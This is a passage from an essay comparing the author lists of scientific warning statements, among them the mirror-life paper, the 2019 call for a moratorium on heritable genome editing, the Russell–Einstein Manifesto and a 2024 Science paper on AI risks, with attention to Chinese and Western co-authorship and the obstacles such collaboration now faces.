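Ornes traces the group back to February 2019 in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia that month to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who attended, later recalled that there "was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room".

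That same year Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risks, began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The more Esvelt read about mirror life, the more it worried him. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't reassure him, and then consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well.

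The group grew as its members looked for people who could find a mistake in the hypothesis. The New York Times (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity experts brought researchers on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. They spent weeks searching the literature for evidence against the hypothesis. One of them, Vaughn Cooper, told the newspaper that they had all done their best to disprove it and had failed.

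Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first, and that some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had shared a grant for such work and gave it up. Choosing authors like these is better than collecting signatures from people who already agree, because a researcher's opinion is more convincing when they have given up a promising project over it.

Selection may still have shaped the author list. Experts who heard the argument and remained unconvinced wouldn't have signed, and neither Ornes nor the *Times* reports how many there were. The foundation behind the project was also looking for catastrophic risks, and Relman began with people he knew.

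Three of the authors worked at Chinese institutions, in Shenzhen, Tianjin and Shanghai. How they joined isn't clear, but Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University may have joined through an earlier joint project. The article draws on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that his university had developed with Johns Hopkins University, which also has authors on the list. Contacts for the Science paper may have come from the Ditchley meeting in a similar way.

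The group's members briefed the White House, the US National Security Agency, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. Having Chinese co-authors did not give them easy access to the Chinese government. "We've talked to the Chinese government indirectly," Glass told Ornes.

The list also did not include Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory builds mirror-image molecules. Zhu told Ornes that mirror organisms were "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and argued against a broad moratorium on early research. He wants scientists to be free to develop mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would make mirror proteins, because they might help to produce medicines. Adamala would set the limit on research at mirror ribosomes. So a reader who took the three Chinese names to mean that Chinese scientists agreed would have missed an objection from a researcher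 in the field.

A broad author list also had practical uses. The authors worked in nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), and they planned follow-up events in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, each hosted by an institution with an author on the list.

### The call for a moratorium on gene-edited babies

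The organisers of a 2019 article in *Nature* had a more specific reason to seek Chinese signatures, because a statement from Western scientists alone could have looked like a rebuke to China. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos, from which at least two babies were born. Four months later, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) called for countries to stop making genetically modified children for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while they agreed on a framework for later decisions. Four of its 18 signatories (22%) worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 16% for the Science paper and 8% for the mirror-life article.

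Lander and colleagues describe themselves as scientists and ethicists who are citizens of seven countries. Many had developed gene-editing technology, spoken at international summits or advised governments. This description gives their qualifications, but not who invited them or who refused. *Nature* named the first five authors above the article and described the others as "specialists from seven countries". The other names are in alphabetical order.

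*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019) reported that Wei Wensheng of Peking University signed because he worried that the controversy would overshadow legitimate gene therapy, which changes a patient's DNA without passing the change on to children. In the same report, Eric Lander, the first author, explained why international support mattered. No court could punish a country that broke a voluntary pledge, he said, but "You can enforce by international opprobrium." A list of mixed nationalities suits that kind of enforcement because disapproval from a country's own scientists is harder to dismiss than disapproval from foreigners.

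Journals can also publish a supporter's endorsement without listing that person as an author. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, endorsed the call in the same issue but did not sign the article.

Eminent people opposed this call too. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, both Nobel laureates, had helped to organise the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering. Like Hinton and LeCun, they disagreed about what to do despite their shared experience. Berg signed the *Nature* article. Baltimore agreed that editing embryos to make babies wasn't yet safe, but he saw no need for a moratorium.

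### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The best-known precedent is a warning about hydrogen bombs that appeared in neither journal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell released it at a press conference in London in July 1955. Eleven people had signed it, nine of them Nobel laureates. Russell wanted signatories from both sides of the Cold War, and he got Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist, and Leopold Infeld, a physicist in Warsaw. He also asked scientists in the Soviet Union and China, as well as Niels Bohr and Otto Hahn, but none of them signed.

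Those refusals show that Bertrand Russell's group reached across the divide less successfully than he had hoped, which a reader couldn't learn from the 11 names. Nobody has published this kind of information about the 2024 list.

Albert Einstein's signature raises the same question as Kahneman's, because he signed in April and died a week later, nearly three months before the release. Two other signatories, Joliot-Curie and Hermann Muller, had reservations about particular sentences, which were published as notes to the text. This kept the wording Einstein had approved and let readers see where the others differed. A four-page journal article has little room for such notes, but readers would have learned more from them than they do from 25 unqualified signatures.

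### The lists side by side

The table counts every country where an author lists an affiliation, but it counts an author as being in China only if their main affiliation is there. For the manifesto, it uses the countries where the signatories lived.

| Text | Authors | Countries | Authors in mainland China | Authors listed under a company | People from outside the technical field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
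| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | A philosopher |
| Heritable genome editing, *Nature*, 2019 | 18 | 7 | 4 | 0 | Ethicists, the head of a patients' organisation |
| AI agents that can't be tested safely, *Science*, April 2024 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Legal scholars |
| The Science paper, May 2024 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 0 | A historian, a psychologist, law and policy specialists |
| Mirror life, *Science*, December 2024 | 38 | 9 | 3 | 0 | A planetary scientist, biosecurity specialists |
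| Evidence-based AI policy, *Science*, July 2025 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Specialists in law, sociology and China policy |
| Malicious AI swarms, *Science*, January 2026 | 22 | 7, plus Taiwan | 0 | 1 (Ressa's news company) | A journalist, a philosopher, a foreign-ministry official |

The company column is the least informative because it shows only how authors chose to be listed. The Science paper has a zero there despite seven declared ties to technology companies.

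### When is a large mixed group worth having?

A large group is most useful when no single specialist can check every step of the argument. In the case of the mirror-life warning, chemists can judge whether anyone could build the molecules, immunologists whether a body would detect the bacteria, and ecologists whether the bacteria would spread. If any of these groups had been missing, as immunologists were in 2019, readers would have had good reason to doubt the conclusion.

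Parts of the Science paper's argument also fall outside computer science, especially those on regulation and on how people behave under competition. Hadfield, Xue and Kahneman could check some of those parts. But the paper has no author from aviation safety, so its authors' fields match its argument less closely.

A long author list carries less weight when its members have already worked together, as many of the 2024 authors had. Schroeder and colleagues make a similar point about fake accounts, which can mislead the public by posing as many independent people.

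A large author group also needs enough work for everyone to contribute. The mirror-life article was published with a 299-page technical report, so 38 people could plausibly have made real contributions. The AI risks paper had no such report.

Responsibility is clearer in a small group. Readers can reasonably assume that each of the five authors who wrote about untestable agents knew the argument well and could defend it. But such a group can't show a minister in Beijing, or a sceptical one in London, that people beyond a few North American universities share its concern. A handful of specialists is probably enough for an article that mainly offers an argument, but an article that asks rival governments to act together needs a mixed list more. This is the strongest reason for the 2024 organisers' choice.

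### Has anyone repeated the Chinese and Western list?

No article on extreme AI risks in *Science* or *Nature* seems to have had both Chinese and Western authors in 2025 or 2026. But in May 2025, after a conference in Singapore, researchers from several countries published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. Six of the eight people who planned it (Bengio, Maharaj, Russell, Song, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang) had already worked together on the 2024 *Science* paper. The Consensus deals with technical research, on which Chinese and American academics can agree without telling either government what to ban.

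Chinese and Western biologists have continued to work together on policy. The Carnegie Endowment convenes a working group that will recommend ways to prevent the creation of mirror life, including what governments and security bodies should do. At least four of its members work at Chinese institutions, and one of them, Weiwen Zhang, also signed the *Science* article. Chinese and Western experts can evidently still write about catastrophic risks together when the technology isn't central to the rivalry between their countries. Both governments want to lead in AI, whereas nobody yet makes money or weapons from mirror bacteria.

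Several obstacles now make a joint article on AI harder to organise than it was in 2023:

- **Sanctions.** The Beijing Academy of AI is still on the US Entity List. American export rules generally exempt published work, so the listing doesn't forbid anyone to sign an opinion article with the academy's staff. It may still make cautious universities discourage the contact.
- **Research-security rules.** In 2025 members of the US House of Representatives attached a proposal called the SAFE Research Act to a defence bill. It would have denied federal research money to scientists who collaborated with people at certain Chinese institutions, and it counted co-authorship as collaboration.
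- **Travel advice.** The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

None of these would stop two professors from agreeing on a text by email. The proposal on research money is probably the most serious for an article like the 2024 one, because many American academics depend on federal grants and would risk far more by signing than they could gain. The travel advice affects the meetings before the writing more than the writing itself, though organisers can hold those meetings in Singapore or Shanghai instead.
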